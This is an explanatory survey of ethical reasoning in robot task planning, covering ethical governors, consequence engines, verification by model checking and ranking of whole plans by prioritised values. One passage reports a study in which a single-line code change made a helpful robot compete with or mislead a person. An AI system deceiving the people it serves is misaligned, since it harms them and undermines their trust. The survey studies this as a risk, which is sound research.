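# Ethical reasoning in robot task planning: how robots weigh user values before they act

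## How robots plan, and where ethical reasoning can enter

Ethical reasoning in robot task planning means using moral rules, predicted consequences or people's stated values to help decide what a robot will do next. It becomes relevant when robots work among people whose needs conflict. For example, two robots, each pushing a passenger in a wheelchair, may reach an elevator that has room for only one wheelchair. A robot guiding one visitor through a shopping mall may meet another who needs help more urgently. Software for getting a robot to its destination is decades old, and since the 2000s researchers have been adding components that check, rank or discuss the ethics of a plan before the robot carries it out.

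Their work belongs to machine ethics, a field that draws on computer science and moral philosophy. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, adopt a definition of the field as concerned with "the consequences of machine behavior toward human users and other machines". They also use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An aircraft autopilot is an implicit ethical agent because its designers made it safe but put no moral terms in its program. An explicit ethical agent reaches decisions using moral premises in its program. Their literature search found 48 explicit ethical agents, including both software and robots.

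### From a goal to a movement

Engineers often describe a robot's behaviour as a hierarchy of goals, tasks and actions. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025), a paper about robots that negotiate with each other, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to take an airport passenger in a wheelchair to a departure gate. Its tasks are to identify the passenger, follow the path towards the gate, locate the nearest elevator, take it, and arrive at the gate. Each task breaks down into actions, the robot's elementary operations, such as pushing the wheelchair towards the elevator or raising an arm to the call button.

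Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, point out that engineers can redraw most robot control architectures as these three layers, which differ in abstraction and time scale. The controller is the software that takes the robot through the layers. An ordinary controller performs the actions as soon as it has its tasks, with no step for considering anyone else's claim to the elevator.

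Something has to supply the tasks in the first place. Programmers often write them out by hand as a script, and then have to revise the script whenever the job, the building or the robot changes. The alternative is a planner, the part of a robot's software that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, survey systems that join a planner to a stock of ready-made skills such as navigation or object detection. The planner has a model of the surroundings, of the job, and of how each skill changes the world, and it uses the model to select which skill to run and when. (What planning researchers call an "action" is one of these skills. It is usually a bigger step than an action in the three-layer scheme, and often closer to a task.)

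Most planners for simple, predictable worlds read their model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation from a 1998 planning competition. A PDDL model has two files. The domain file holds what stays the same from one job to the next: the kinds of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the available actions. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For the airport, "enter elevator" might require that the robot and the elevator are on the same floor and that the elevator is empty. Its effects would be that the robot is inside and the elevator is no longer empty. The problem file describes one job: where everything is now, and which facts must hold at the end, such as the passenger being at gate 11. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that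 ends with the goal met, where each action's preconditions hold when the robot performs it. Here the robot might go to the elevator, enter, ride up one floor, leave, and go to gate 11.

A planner of this kind can consider only what its model contains. Suppose another passenger at the elevator is about to miss a flight. That affects the plan only if someone has included it in the model and made it a precondition, a cost or part of the goal. Much of the work of making a planner ethical is deciding which facts to include and how they should affect the plan.

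The way a task is described also affects how a moral rule can be included. Wertheim and Brafman distinguish goal-based descriptions, which list the properties of an acceptable end state, from reward-based ones, which assign values to states and costs to actions and have the robot seek the highest total. In a goal-based description, a moral rule can rule out any plan that contains a given step. In a reward-based one, a harm is most naturally a penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh unless the designer makes the penalty prohibitive.

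Two further features of planning make it hard to approve a plan just once. First, the simplest planners are built on the assumption that the starting state is known and every action works as described, but in practice an elevator may be broken, for example. Wertheim and Brafman therefore describe systems that update their model of the world after each action and plan again if they observe something unexpected. Approval of the old plan does not carry over to the new one. Second, the planner's model is coarse. It may contain only a location called "kitchen", while the navigation skill needs exact coordinates. A route that looks harmless in the plan may run very close to someone on crutches once those coordinates are filled in.

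### Where ethics can enter

Ethics can enter as early as the choice of goal. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) study a robot that is guiding Alice and a small child to a bathroom when Bob, an elderly man, asks it the way to a pharmacy. The robot's tasks and actions follow from the goal it adopts, so it makes the moral decision before it starts planning. In the RobEthiChor airport case, by contrast, both robots keep their goals and conflict over a single task, taking the elevator. Memon and colleagues chose to work with tasks because users can understand them. A passenger can have a view on who should take the elevator first, but probably not on when the robot should raise its arm.

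Ethical reasoning can also enter during the search for a plan. A designer can forbid certain actions, penalize them, or have the planner produce several complete plans and then rank them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that uses the ranking approach. Its planning component returns candidate plans along with the ethical principles each would violate, and ETHAN ranks them using a policy that depends on the situation. Evaluating whole plans can reveal problems that evaluating single steps would miss, since individually harmless steps can combine into something objectionable.

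Most of the early robots checked whether an action was ethical just before executing it. The check may be done by an ethical governor, which blocks or changes a proposed action that breaks a rule, or by a consequence engine, which simulates each possible action and scores the predicted outcome. Vanderelst and Winfield put their checking component in a fourth layer alongside the usual three, where it can examine a goal, a task or an action. They accept that designers could spread the same function through the existing layers, and that humans probably have no separate system for moral reasoning. They prefer a separate layer because it works as a fail-safe and others can inspect and formally verify it independently of the rest of the controller. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, also add a separate ethical layer to a conventional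 layered controller.

A late check is limited by the options that reach it. Dennis and Fisher observe that most of the implemented systems are reactive, meaning that they veto or rank options proposed by another component. If every option is bad, a veto leaves the robot standing still, which can itself do harm. Even when a check works well, the reason may lie in another component. In one version of the consequence engine, built on Nao humanoid robots, the underlying controller passed on only a few options for practical reasons. Dennis and Fisher infer that ethical considerations had already shaped that short list, inside a component that nobody had labelled ethical. They want such systems to be proactive as well, able to suggest actions that the controller did not offer.

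The last place ethical reasoning can enter is a conversation with the user. At the elevator, the robot could ask its passenger whether she minds waiting, or explain why it has stopped. A user's answer may supply a missing fact, rule out a plan or replace the goal, so a conversation can affect the reasoning at any of the other points of entry. But conversation takes time. A system that advises a committee has minutes to work in, while a robot that must step between a person and a hazard has a fraction of a second.

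### Rules, outcomes and learning

Designers still have to choose which ethics to put in. Philosophers usually distinguish ethical theories by what makes an act right. In consequentialist ethics, an act is good if its outcome does the most for people's well-being. In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an act is right if it accords with a duty, such as the duty to help someone in distress. In rule-based ethics, whether an act is right depends on a list of explicit permissions and prohibitions.

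In robotics, duties and rules often coincide, because a programmer who wants to implement a duty generally writes it as a rule. But Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a system may follow rules only because those rules maximise well-being in the long run, and from the outside it can look just like one built on duties. They illustrate the main theories with a woman who defends an elderly man from teenagers harassing him on the subway. A consequentialist approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, a deontologist because she did her duty to help, and a virtue ethicist because she showed courage and benevolence. Few robot builders have tried virtue ethics, which focuses on character, because it is hard to say what a machine's character would be.

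The ethical theories that builders use also have practical problems. Theories based on strict rules need an amendment for every exception, and two rules may conflict. Theories based on outcomes are difficult to apply because outcomes are hard to foresee and harder to measure in a single unit. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) found no consensus on which theory suits which domain, or which programming technique suits which theory.

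Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach instead classify methods by how the ethics gets into the machine. In a top-down method, people state the principles and programmers translate them into a form the machine can apply. The machine's behaviour is predictable, but the translation can distort the principles, and the designer must decide in advance which situations the rules will cover. In a bottom-up method, the machine learns from examples or rewards, so it doesn't need a complete list of rules, but it may learn the wrong lesson from its data or fail on cases unlike those it learned from. Hybrid methods combine the two, for example by fixing some principles in advance and learning from expert judgments how to weigh them.

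### Whose values

Both kinds of method leave open whose ethics the robot acts on. Memon and colleagues complain that most earlier systems follow principles chosen by their designers, and that the people the robots serve have no say. For example, a designer's principle might be that a robot never blocks an emergency exit, whoever the passenger is, while a user might value letting elderly people go first. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes values as fundamental principles that guide human behaviour. People share many values but rank them differently.

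Values in this sense are more than preferences about service. Planners have long treated a wish for a faster or smoother route as a soft constraint, which the robot satisfies if possible. RobEthiChor treats moral preferences as soft constraints too, so the planner's calculations can look much the same. But a wish for a smooth ride concerns only the person who has it, while "let injured people go first" concerns what other people are owed, and acting on it may require the user to give something up. Autili and colleagues add that there is often no clear test of whether the robot has satisfied an ethical preference. Anyone can measure whether a trip took under ten minutes, but people who agree that a robot should show consideration for an anxious stranger may still disagree about whether it showed enough.

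The papers on negotiating robots borrow the terms "hard ethics" and "soft ethics" from the philosopher Luciano Floridi to mark the limits of users' say, but they change what the terms mean. *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018) describes hard ethics as the moral reasoning that "makes or shapes the law", and soft ethics as reasoning about what one ought to do over and above existing regulation. A companion article, *Soft Ethics* (Floridi, 2018), uses Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat as an example of hard ethics, because she was right even though the law was against her. Soft ethics, by contrast, never goes against the law.

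In the robot papers, hard ethics means the laws and binding rules themselves, and soft ethics means the ethical preferences of individuals. The robots that Reichert and colleagues describe act on their users' preferences unless doing so would break the law. Autili and colleagues treat hard ethics as a set of limits and soft ethics as the choices left within them. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. It must always obey aviation safety rules and airspace regulations, but reasonable people differ on how to balance good data against the neighbours' privacy and the disturbance to wildlife.

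The change of meaning creates two problems. Floridi recommends soft ethics only where the law is already morally sound, and a robot that takes the local law as its outer limit cannot recognise a bad law. The label "hard ethics" can also lend authority to rules that are not laws. Memon and colleagues give "first come, first served" as an example of the hard ethics their robots fall back on when negotiation fails. This is a queuing convention, and many people would set it aside for someone who is ill.

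### Two senses of consulting the user

A robot can apply its user's values without consulting the user at the moment of decision. In profile-based negotiation, software bargains on people's behalf using stored ethical profiles, which record whom each user would favour and how strongly. Memon and colleagues imagine two airport passengers, an injured athlete named Alice and an elderly traveller named Bob who is late for a flight. Each scans a robot with a phone, shares a profile through an app and ticks the conditions that apply that day. When the robots meet at the elevator, they exchange offers, and Alice's robot gives way because her profile favours elderly people and people in an emergency. The robot does not check this decision with Alice, who may have filled in the profile long before, for a different trip.

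In live consultation, the robot talks with the user during the task to ask questions, explain or bargain. Dennis and Fisher describe a support robot in a smoker's home. People are entitled to smoke in their own homes, but it is reasonable to make sure they know the risks. The robot might check that the owner understands them and, if so, leave the matter alone from then on. It has to find out what the person knows and wants before it can judge whether intervening would be right.

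Memon and colleagues give reasons to prefer the stored profile. Passengers may share no language, be shy, or not want to discuss their health with a stranger. The design also lets the robots hand control back so that Alice and Bob can settle the question between themselves.

The word "runtime", common in this literature, can blur the difference between updating a user's ethical preferences and applying ones recorded earlier, since both can happen while a robot is operating. Autili and colleagues argue that a system should gather and revise these preferences at runtime because they shift with people and circumstances. But two robots comparing old profiles are also reasoning at runtime. If a passenger opens the app halfway to the gate and marks herself as late, she tells the robot about her situation but not whether she would still let an injured stranger go ahead of her. In profile-based negotiation,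 the robot takes that answer from her profile.

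## Checking each action against rules and simulated consequences

### The ethical governor

According to Dennis and Fisher, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology usually get credit for the first working system of machine ethical reasoning. Their 2009 ethical governor, designed for military robots, was meant to keep an armed autonomous aircraft within the laws of war and its mission's rules of engagement. It is named after the mechanical governor that stops a steam engine from running outside safe limits.

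The governor sits between the controller, which proposes actions, and the hardware that performs them. When the controller proposes an action involving lethal force, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark", and compares them with stored constraints. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, written as a logical formula with a plain-language description. If the statements match a prohibition, the governor suppresses the action and reports the prohibition so that the planner or the human operator can look for an alternative.

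The governor allows an action only if it violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. If the action passes both checks, the governor searches for the variant with the least expected harm to bystanders and uses it in place of the original proposal. If every variant would do too much harm relative to the importance of the target, the aircraft does not act.

Arkin's group ran the governor in simulation. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, its controller proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it under the rule protecting cultural property. The governor applied the rule correctly to facts that the scenario supplied. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies assume the robot can already accurately identify the people and objects around it. Nallur doubts that any known governor could make the inferences needed to judge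 whether a response is proportional.

Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that he meant the architecture to generalise beyond weapons. His group later adapted it to health care, where it monitors conversations between patients and caregivers.

A more recent governor replaces the handwritten constraints with a language classifier. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, took a small language model, DistilBERT, and trained it on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Given a description of a robot arm's next task, the model estimates the probability that the task is unethical. The governor then calculates a risk score:

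$$R = 0.6\,p_{\text{unsafe}} + 0.2\,(1 - p_{\max}) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the estimated probability that the task is unethical, $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the more likely verdict, and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the two probabilities. If $R$ is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose. The formula is meant to make the arm more careful when the model is uncertain. But with only two verdicts, the variance is highest when the model is most confident, so the variance term partly cancels the uncertainty term.

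The classifier correctly classified about 73% of the descriptions held back from training. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, or about a third, which is a poor result for a filter meant to be cautious. It also uses only the wording of the task, so a person standing too close to the arm doesn't affect the result unless the description mentions them. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested the governor only on simulated tasks.

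### The consequence engine

When Arkin's governor vetoes an action, the aircraft holds its fire and carries on with its mission. That default suits a weapon better than a robot whose inaction could hurt someone. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, set out to build a robot that would risk itself to keep someone else from harm. Their consequence engine is a simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving nearby. Starting from everyone's current position, it simulates each of the robot's possible next actions in turn to predict what would happen to the robot and the others. Another component scores the danger in each outcome. The controller chooses an action only after the engine has simulated all of them.

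Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. They score a safe outcome as 0, a low-speed collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
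| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

A robot concerned only with its own safety would go left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues add a rule that can override that choice. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks from the actions safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the human. Here it goes right and bumps into the human before she reaches the hole.

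For the physical robots they replaced this rule with a weighted sum. According to Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, the sum covered danger to the humans, danger to the robot, the robot's distance from its goal, and its distance from the humans. The last of these mainly made the robot react faster to an emergency. Without it, the score of an action $a$ has the form

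$$S(a) = -\bigl(w_H D_H(a) + w_R D_R(a) + w_G L(a)\bigr)$$

where $D_H$ is the danger to humans, $D_R$ is the danger to the robot, $L$ is the distance left to the goal, and each $w$ is a weight chosen by the designer. The robot performs the action with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero.

This example uses invented distances and weights to compare two actions from the table, "ahead and left" and "ahead and right". Going left leaves the robot 1 metre from its goal, and going right leaves it 2 metres away. The weights are 10 for danger to humans, 2 for danger to the robot and 1 for distance. Going left scores −(10×10 + 2×0 + 1×1) = −101. Going right scores −(10×4 + 2×4 + 1×2) = −50, so the robot goes right and intercepts the person.

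If the designer lowers the weight on danger to humans from 10 to 1 and changes nothing else, the simulator still predicts the same outcomes, but going left now scores −11 and going right scores −14, so the robot saves itself and lets the person fall. With these figures, the robot's choice switches at a weight of 1.5.

### Trials with one and two people in danger

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. One e-puck, the ethical robot, had the consequence engine. Others played the humans. They drove straight towards the hole, which they could not detect, but steered away from obstacles, so the ethical robot could "rescue" one by getting in its way.

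The e-puck relied on a motion-tracking system for everyone's position and on a laptop, connected by Wi-Fi, to run the simulation. Every half second, the engine simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible actions, which were grid points the robot could drive to. Winfield and colleagues had programmed the model of the arena in advance, so the robot could not have handled changes to the arena.

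In the first trial the robot was alone, and it avoided the hole every time. In the second, one "human" was heading for the hole, and the robot intercepted it in every run before going on to its own goal. The third trial had two "humans" starting at the same distance from the hole. The robot rescued at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Winfield (2014), in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that the robot rescued one "human" in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

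The 14 failures are odd because the robot had time to save one of the two "humans". Winfield found from the videos that it failed because it "dithers". It set off towards one "human", detected the danger to the other almost immediately, and turned. The engine rescored every action each half second, and the controller kept no record of what it had been doing. When two rescues have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in anyone's position can reverse their order, and each reversal wastes time. The successes also depended a good deal on chance. The e-pucks never started at exactly the same place or moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger slightly earlier and the robot was well on its way before the engine detected the other.

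Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for such cases but decided against it, partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma and partly because Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. It is reasonable to leave the choice of whom to save to ethicists, but a rule that only made the robot finish the rescue it had started would not have needed one, and it would probably have prevented many of the 14 failures. A reader commented on the blog post that Isaac Asimov had given his fictional robots a random factor for this situation. The 58% is therefore better read as a measure of how the robot handled ties than of how good its ethics were.

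### An ethical layer on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield applied the idea to Nao robots and put the simulation and scoring into the separate ethical layer described earlier. One Nao had the layer and another played the human. The arena contained two tables, one of which the experimenters designated as dangerous. The "human" could verbally order the other robot to go to either table.

About once a second, the robot inferred from the direction of the "human's" gaze which table the "human" was heading for. It then considered up to five destinations: the two tables and three points along the path it expected the "human" to take. It discarded any point it could not reach before the "human". For each remaining option, the layer predicted where both robots would end up and gave each robot a safety score between 0 and 1. The score dropped steeply near the dangerous table. If the "human" scored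 above 0.75, the layer ranked the option by the robot's own safety and by whether it obeyed the order. Otherwise, the layer ranked the option only by the safety of the "human".

Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's three laws of robotics as their test, without endorsing them as a moral code. The laws tell a robot to protect humans first, obey orders second and protect itself third. In four experiments, the robot:

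- avoided the dangerous table when it had no orders and nobody else was at risk;
- went to the dangerous table when ordered to;
- blocked the path of a "human" walking towards danger, although this took it closer to the danger itself;
- put off obeying an order until it had stopped the "human", and then carried the order out.

The layer also had a partial remedy for dithering. It imposed an option only if that option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so small fluctuations in the scores could not keep changing the robot's course. But Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer with only one "human". If two people were in equal danger, the two best rescues would score about the same, and the layer would impose neither.

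*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) shows that the same machinery can also produce unethical behavior. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a Nao robot to help a "human" in a guessing game by predicting its choice and pointing out the right answer. One single-line change to the code that evaluates outcomes made the robot compete with the "human", and another made it mislead the "human". A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them, so better models of people increase both the potential benefit and the potential harm. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires regulation and law. Nallur adds that even a typing error in the scoring code could reverse a robot's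 priorities.

### What verification proved

Experiments like these cover a few dozen runs at most. Dennis and colleagues used model checking to find out what a consequence engine would choose in every case. A model checker is a program that works through all possible executions of another program and tests whether a given logical statement is true in all of them.

They first rewrote the engine in a simple language that the checker could handle, and replaced the weighted sum with an order of precedence. The rewritten engine keeps only the actions least harmful to humans, and from those keeps the ones least harmful to the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal, so no benefit to the robot can make up for extra danger to a human. Winfield and colleagues had achieved the same effect on the e-pucks by setting the weights far enough apart.

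Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine in isolation. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. The checker covered all 65,536 possible cases. It proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. Similar proofs for the other outcomes confirmed that the engine follows the intended order of priorities.

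To see what happened to the humans, rather than what the engine predicted, Dennis and colleagues put the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. A robot and two humans started along one side, and at each step each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human never fell in if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that human. One human was always safe, but the other fell in with a probability of about 72%.

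The cause was the robot's first move. The robot could not tell that a human was in danger until the human had moved, so it began with an ordinary step towards its goal. That step always took it to the same far corner, where the hole lay between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. The 72% figure comes from a crude grid and is weak evidence about physical robots. But the result shows that an engine with proven priorities can still leave someone in serious danger because of a move made before any ethical question arose.

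Dennis and colleagues list further limits of the engine. It simulates only one action at a time, so it may take a harmless step that leaves it with only bad options. It treats an outcome as equally serious in every context. Its predictions are only as accurate as its simulator, and people have to supply its priorities. Bremner and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They think verification can establish that the robot acts "for the right reasons", given the information it has.

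Bremner and colleagues' system addressed two earlier weaknesses. Dennis and colleagues had verified a rewritten engine instead of the code that ran on the e-pucks, so Bremner's team built a translator that let the model checker examine a physical robot's ethical rules directly. They also added a module that can devise new plans when the controller's proposals are unsatisfactory, and a recorder, or "ethical black box", that logs each decision for later inspection.

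Showing that the priorities are the right ones takes a comparison with human judgment, because a proof of this kind cannot establish it. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one such method, an "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with the choice an ethicist would make.

### Judging a whole trajectory

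A robot that passes slightly too close to a patient once is a minor nuisance, but one that does it all day is a problem. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that keeps count. For each norm, such as safety, privacy or fairness, designers write a function that is zero or positive when the robot complies and negative when it does not. The filter multiplies the size of each violation by a weight and adds up the results, giving the deviation $\Psi$. It then replaces the proposed action $u_{\text{base}}$ with the action $u$ that minimises

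$$\lVert u - u_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \eta\,\Psi(u)$$

The squared term penalises large departures from the original proposal, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the filter corrects violations. The filter leaves actions that break no norm unchanged and shifts the others slightly in a better direction, whereas Arkin's governor would have blocked them or looked for milder variants.

Batzorig and colleagues call the running total of deviations, with later ones discounted, "mechanical guilt". The term refers only to a number that a supervisor can read, and doesn't imply that the robot has feelings. Suppose the norm is to stay 1 metre away from people, with a weight of 1 and no discounting. A robot that passes someone at 90 centimetres adds 0.1 to the total, so ten such passes add 1. Driving right up against someone once would also add 1, although most people would consider that much worse than ten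 near passes. Batzorig and colleagues mention that designers can raise violations to a higher power, which would make large ones count for more relative to small ones.

The basic filter also checks only one step at a time. To judge a trajectory in advance, the robot must predict several steps ahead and weigh the sequence's usefulness against its expected deviations. Batzorig and colleagues give a formula for this and prove that putting more weight on the norms never increases expected guilt if the robot follows the optimal policy under that formula. They do not prove that guilt falls to zero, and a useful enough task can still outweigh a violation.

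Batzorig and colleagues mainly tested their filter in a simulation of four agents crossing a shared space to reach separate goals. With no filter, near-collisions occurred in 18.7% of time steps. A filter containing only norms about each agent's own behaviour reduced this to 17.9%. Adding a norm about the distance between agents reduced it to 3.1%, and adding a penalty for collective deadlock reduced it to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Most of the improvement came from the distance norm, which targets the near-collisions the test measured, and the test offers little evidence that judging trajectories works better than judging actions. They did not compare their filter with a governor or a consequence engine, and they name trials on physical robots as a next step.

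### What the checks leave out about the user

None of these designs represents what a particular person values, though all are meant to protect people and some do within narrow limits. The Nao robot's model of a human consisted of four assumptions: the human walks in a straight line, is less safe closer to the danger, stops within half a metre of the robot, and prefers the robot to follow orders. Only the last assumption concerns what a person wants, and it is the same for everyone.

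These checks give the robots little guidance at the airport elevator, where Alice is injured and Bob is elderly and late for a flight. Entering the elevator breaks no safety rule, so a governor would allow either robot to do it. A consequence engine would find that both passengers are safe whoever goes first. Because the danger scores are equal, each robot would choose based on distance to the goal and try to get in. Alice might gladly let an elderly man go ahead of her, but the calculation doesn't include that wish.

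Dennis and Fisher observe that simulating movement is a good way to predict collisions but not to predict whether an action will infringe someone's autonomy. They add that it is unlikely to capture how private information spreads within a family. Better simulation would not supply this kind of information, so the robot may have to ask for it, as in their example of the smoker's home.

Some of the designs could accommodate this information. The engine that Dennis and colleagues verified ranks humans above robots and treats all humans alike, but they note that it could just as well rank individuals. Batzorig and colleagues allow for norms about fairness and privacy and recognise that the people affected may disagree about them, but leave learning norms from human feedback to future work. So a designer could add Alice's wish to her robot's scoring formula as a term, but would still need to learn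 from Alice how much weight to give it.

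## Choosing among whole plans by ethical rankings, costs and constraints

Arkin's governor and Winfield's consequence engine both judge the robot's next action, but some wrongs come only from several actions together. Suppose a hospital robot has to park two linen carts in a corridor with a fire exit at each end. Blocking either exit alone is harmless, since people can still leave by the other, but a plan that blocks both leaves no way out. A check before each action would catch the problem only when the robot arrived with the second cart, and the robot might then have nowhere else to put it. A planner that judges the whole plan can find a better arrangement before the robot moves anything.

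Judging steps one at a time can also forbid too much. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel point out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) that a utilitarian check on each step would rule out any action that temporarily makes things worse, even if a much better outcome depends on it. Such a check would stop a robot from waking a patient to give her urgent medicine.

### Ranking plans by the values they satisfy

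To judge a whole plan, a designer needs a way to write values that cover a stretch of time, such as "never do anything dangerous". *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about a sequence of states. "Never do anything dangerous" becomes $G\,\neg\text{dangerous}$, where $G$ means "at every point from now on". One of the paper's more complex examples is a rule to close outside doors immediately after opening them in cold weather. A designer could write this as $G\bigl((\text{cold} \wedge \text{open}) \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{open}\bigr)$, where $X$ means "at the next point".

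To evaluate a plan, the software starts from the known initial state and applies the effects of each action in order. This produces a sequence of states, and each value is either true or false of that sequence.

Sometimes no plan satisfies every value, which Grandi and colleagues call a moral conflict. They considered having the robot give up as few values as possible. Under that rule, though, breaking "do not kill humans" is no worse than breaking "do not leave the door open", because each counts as one value. They therefore sort values into levels of priority and compare plans lexicographically, meaning that a lower level matters only if two plans do equally well at every level above it.

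They define "equally well" in two ways. Under the stricter definition, one plan beats another at a level only if it satisfies all the values the other does and at least one more. If one plan protects a patient's privacy, the other keeps the ward quiet, and both values are on the same level, neither plan wins and the comparison stops. Under the looser definition, the software counts the satisfied values, so the two plans tie at one each and the software compares them at the next level.

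Grandi and colleagues call the robot's task goals "desires" and rank them together with the values. They call the desires' position in this ranking the morality level. With two levels of values, a morality level of 1 puts the desires first, 2 puts them between the two levels, and 3 puts them last.

In one example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. The two plans compare as follows when the robot is far from the theatre.

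| | Ask, then move | Sound horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | satisfied | satisfied |
| Never annoying | satisfied | violated |
| Reaches destination | satisfied | satisfied |
| Reaches it without delay | violated | satisfied |

At a morality level of 3, the robot compares the plans in the order shown in the table. They tie on danger, and asking causes less annoyance, so the robot asks without considering its desires. For an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the designer might lower the morality level to 2. The plans still tie on danger, but the robot considers its desires next. Sounding the horn satisfies both desires and asking satisfies only one, so the robot sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre, the horn would violate the top value, so the robot asks, however urgent the delivery. At a morality level of 1, it would sound the horn even there, so Grandi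 and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to levels 2 and 3.

Oddly, the robot has to become less "moral" to help a patient in surgery. The reason for hurrying is ethical, but the model represents it as the robot's own desire. A designer could get the same behaviour by adding the value "blood reaches an operation in time" and ranking it above "never annoying", which would also make it easier to see why the robot uses its horn.

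Grandi and colleagues worked out how hard these calculations are for a computer. Comparing two given plans is easy, because the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Finding out whether the robot faces a moral conflict, whether it is giving up more values than it must, or whether a better plan exists within a given length is much harder. These problems are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves every case quickly. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, so adding values doesn't make planning harder in this sense. But a robot often could not be sure that it had found the best plan, and Grandi and colleagues suggest looking for methods that find plans close to the best.

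Grandi and colleagues assume a single robot in a known environment, where only the robot changes anything and every action succeeds. They left testing on simple robots to future work, so the hospital case illustrates how the ranking works but provides no evidence of how a physical robot would behave in a real hospital.

### Testing whether a plan is permissible

Even the better of two plans may be wrong to carry out, so Felix Lindner and his colleagues test whether a plan is permissible at all. Their earlier system, HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), applied several ethical theories to single actions. Nallur explains that HERA represents actions and their consequences as a graph of causes and effects, and each theory as a logical formula, so the same graph can be used with several theories. However, a person has to build the graph, and the robot cannot revise it when circumstances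 change.

For plans, Lindner and colleagues give every action and every fact a number that is positive if it is morally good, zero if neutral and negative if bad. They then define six tests:

- **Deontology:** no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- **Utilitarianism:** no reachable outcome has a higher total than the plan's outcome.
- **Do no harm:** any harm present at the end would still be there if the robot had skipped any of its actions, in any combination.
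- **Asimov's first law:** no other plan would have avoided any harm present at the end.
- **Do no instrumental harm:** no harm present at the end is a means to the goal.
- **Double effect:** the plan passes the tests for deontology and instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the good in the outcome outweighs the bad.

The principle of double effect, an old idea in moral philosophy, allows a person to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to that good.

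Lindner and colleagues apply the tests to two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him and stop the trolley.

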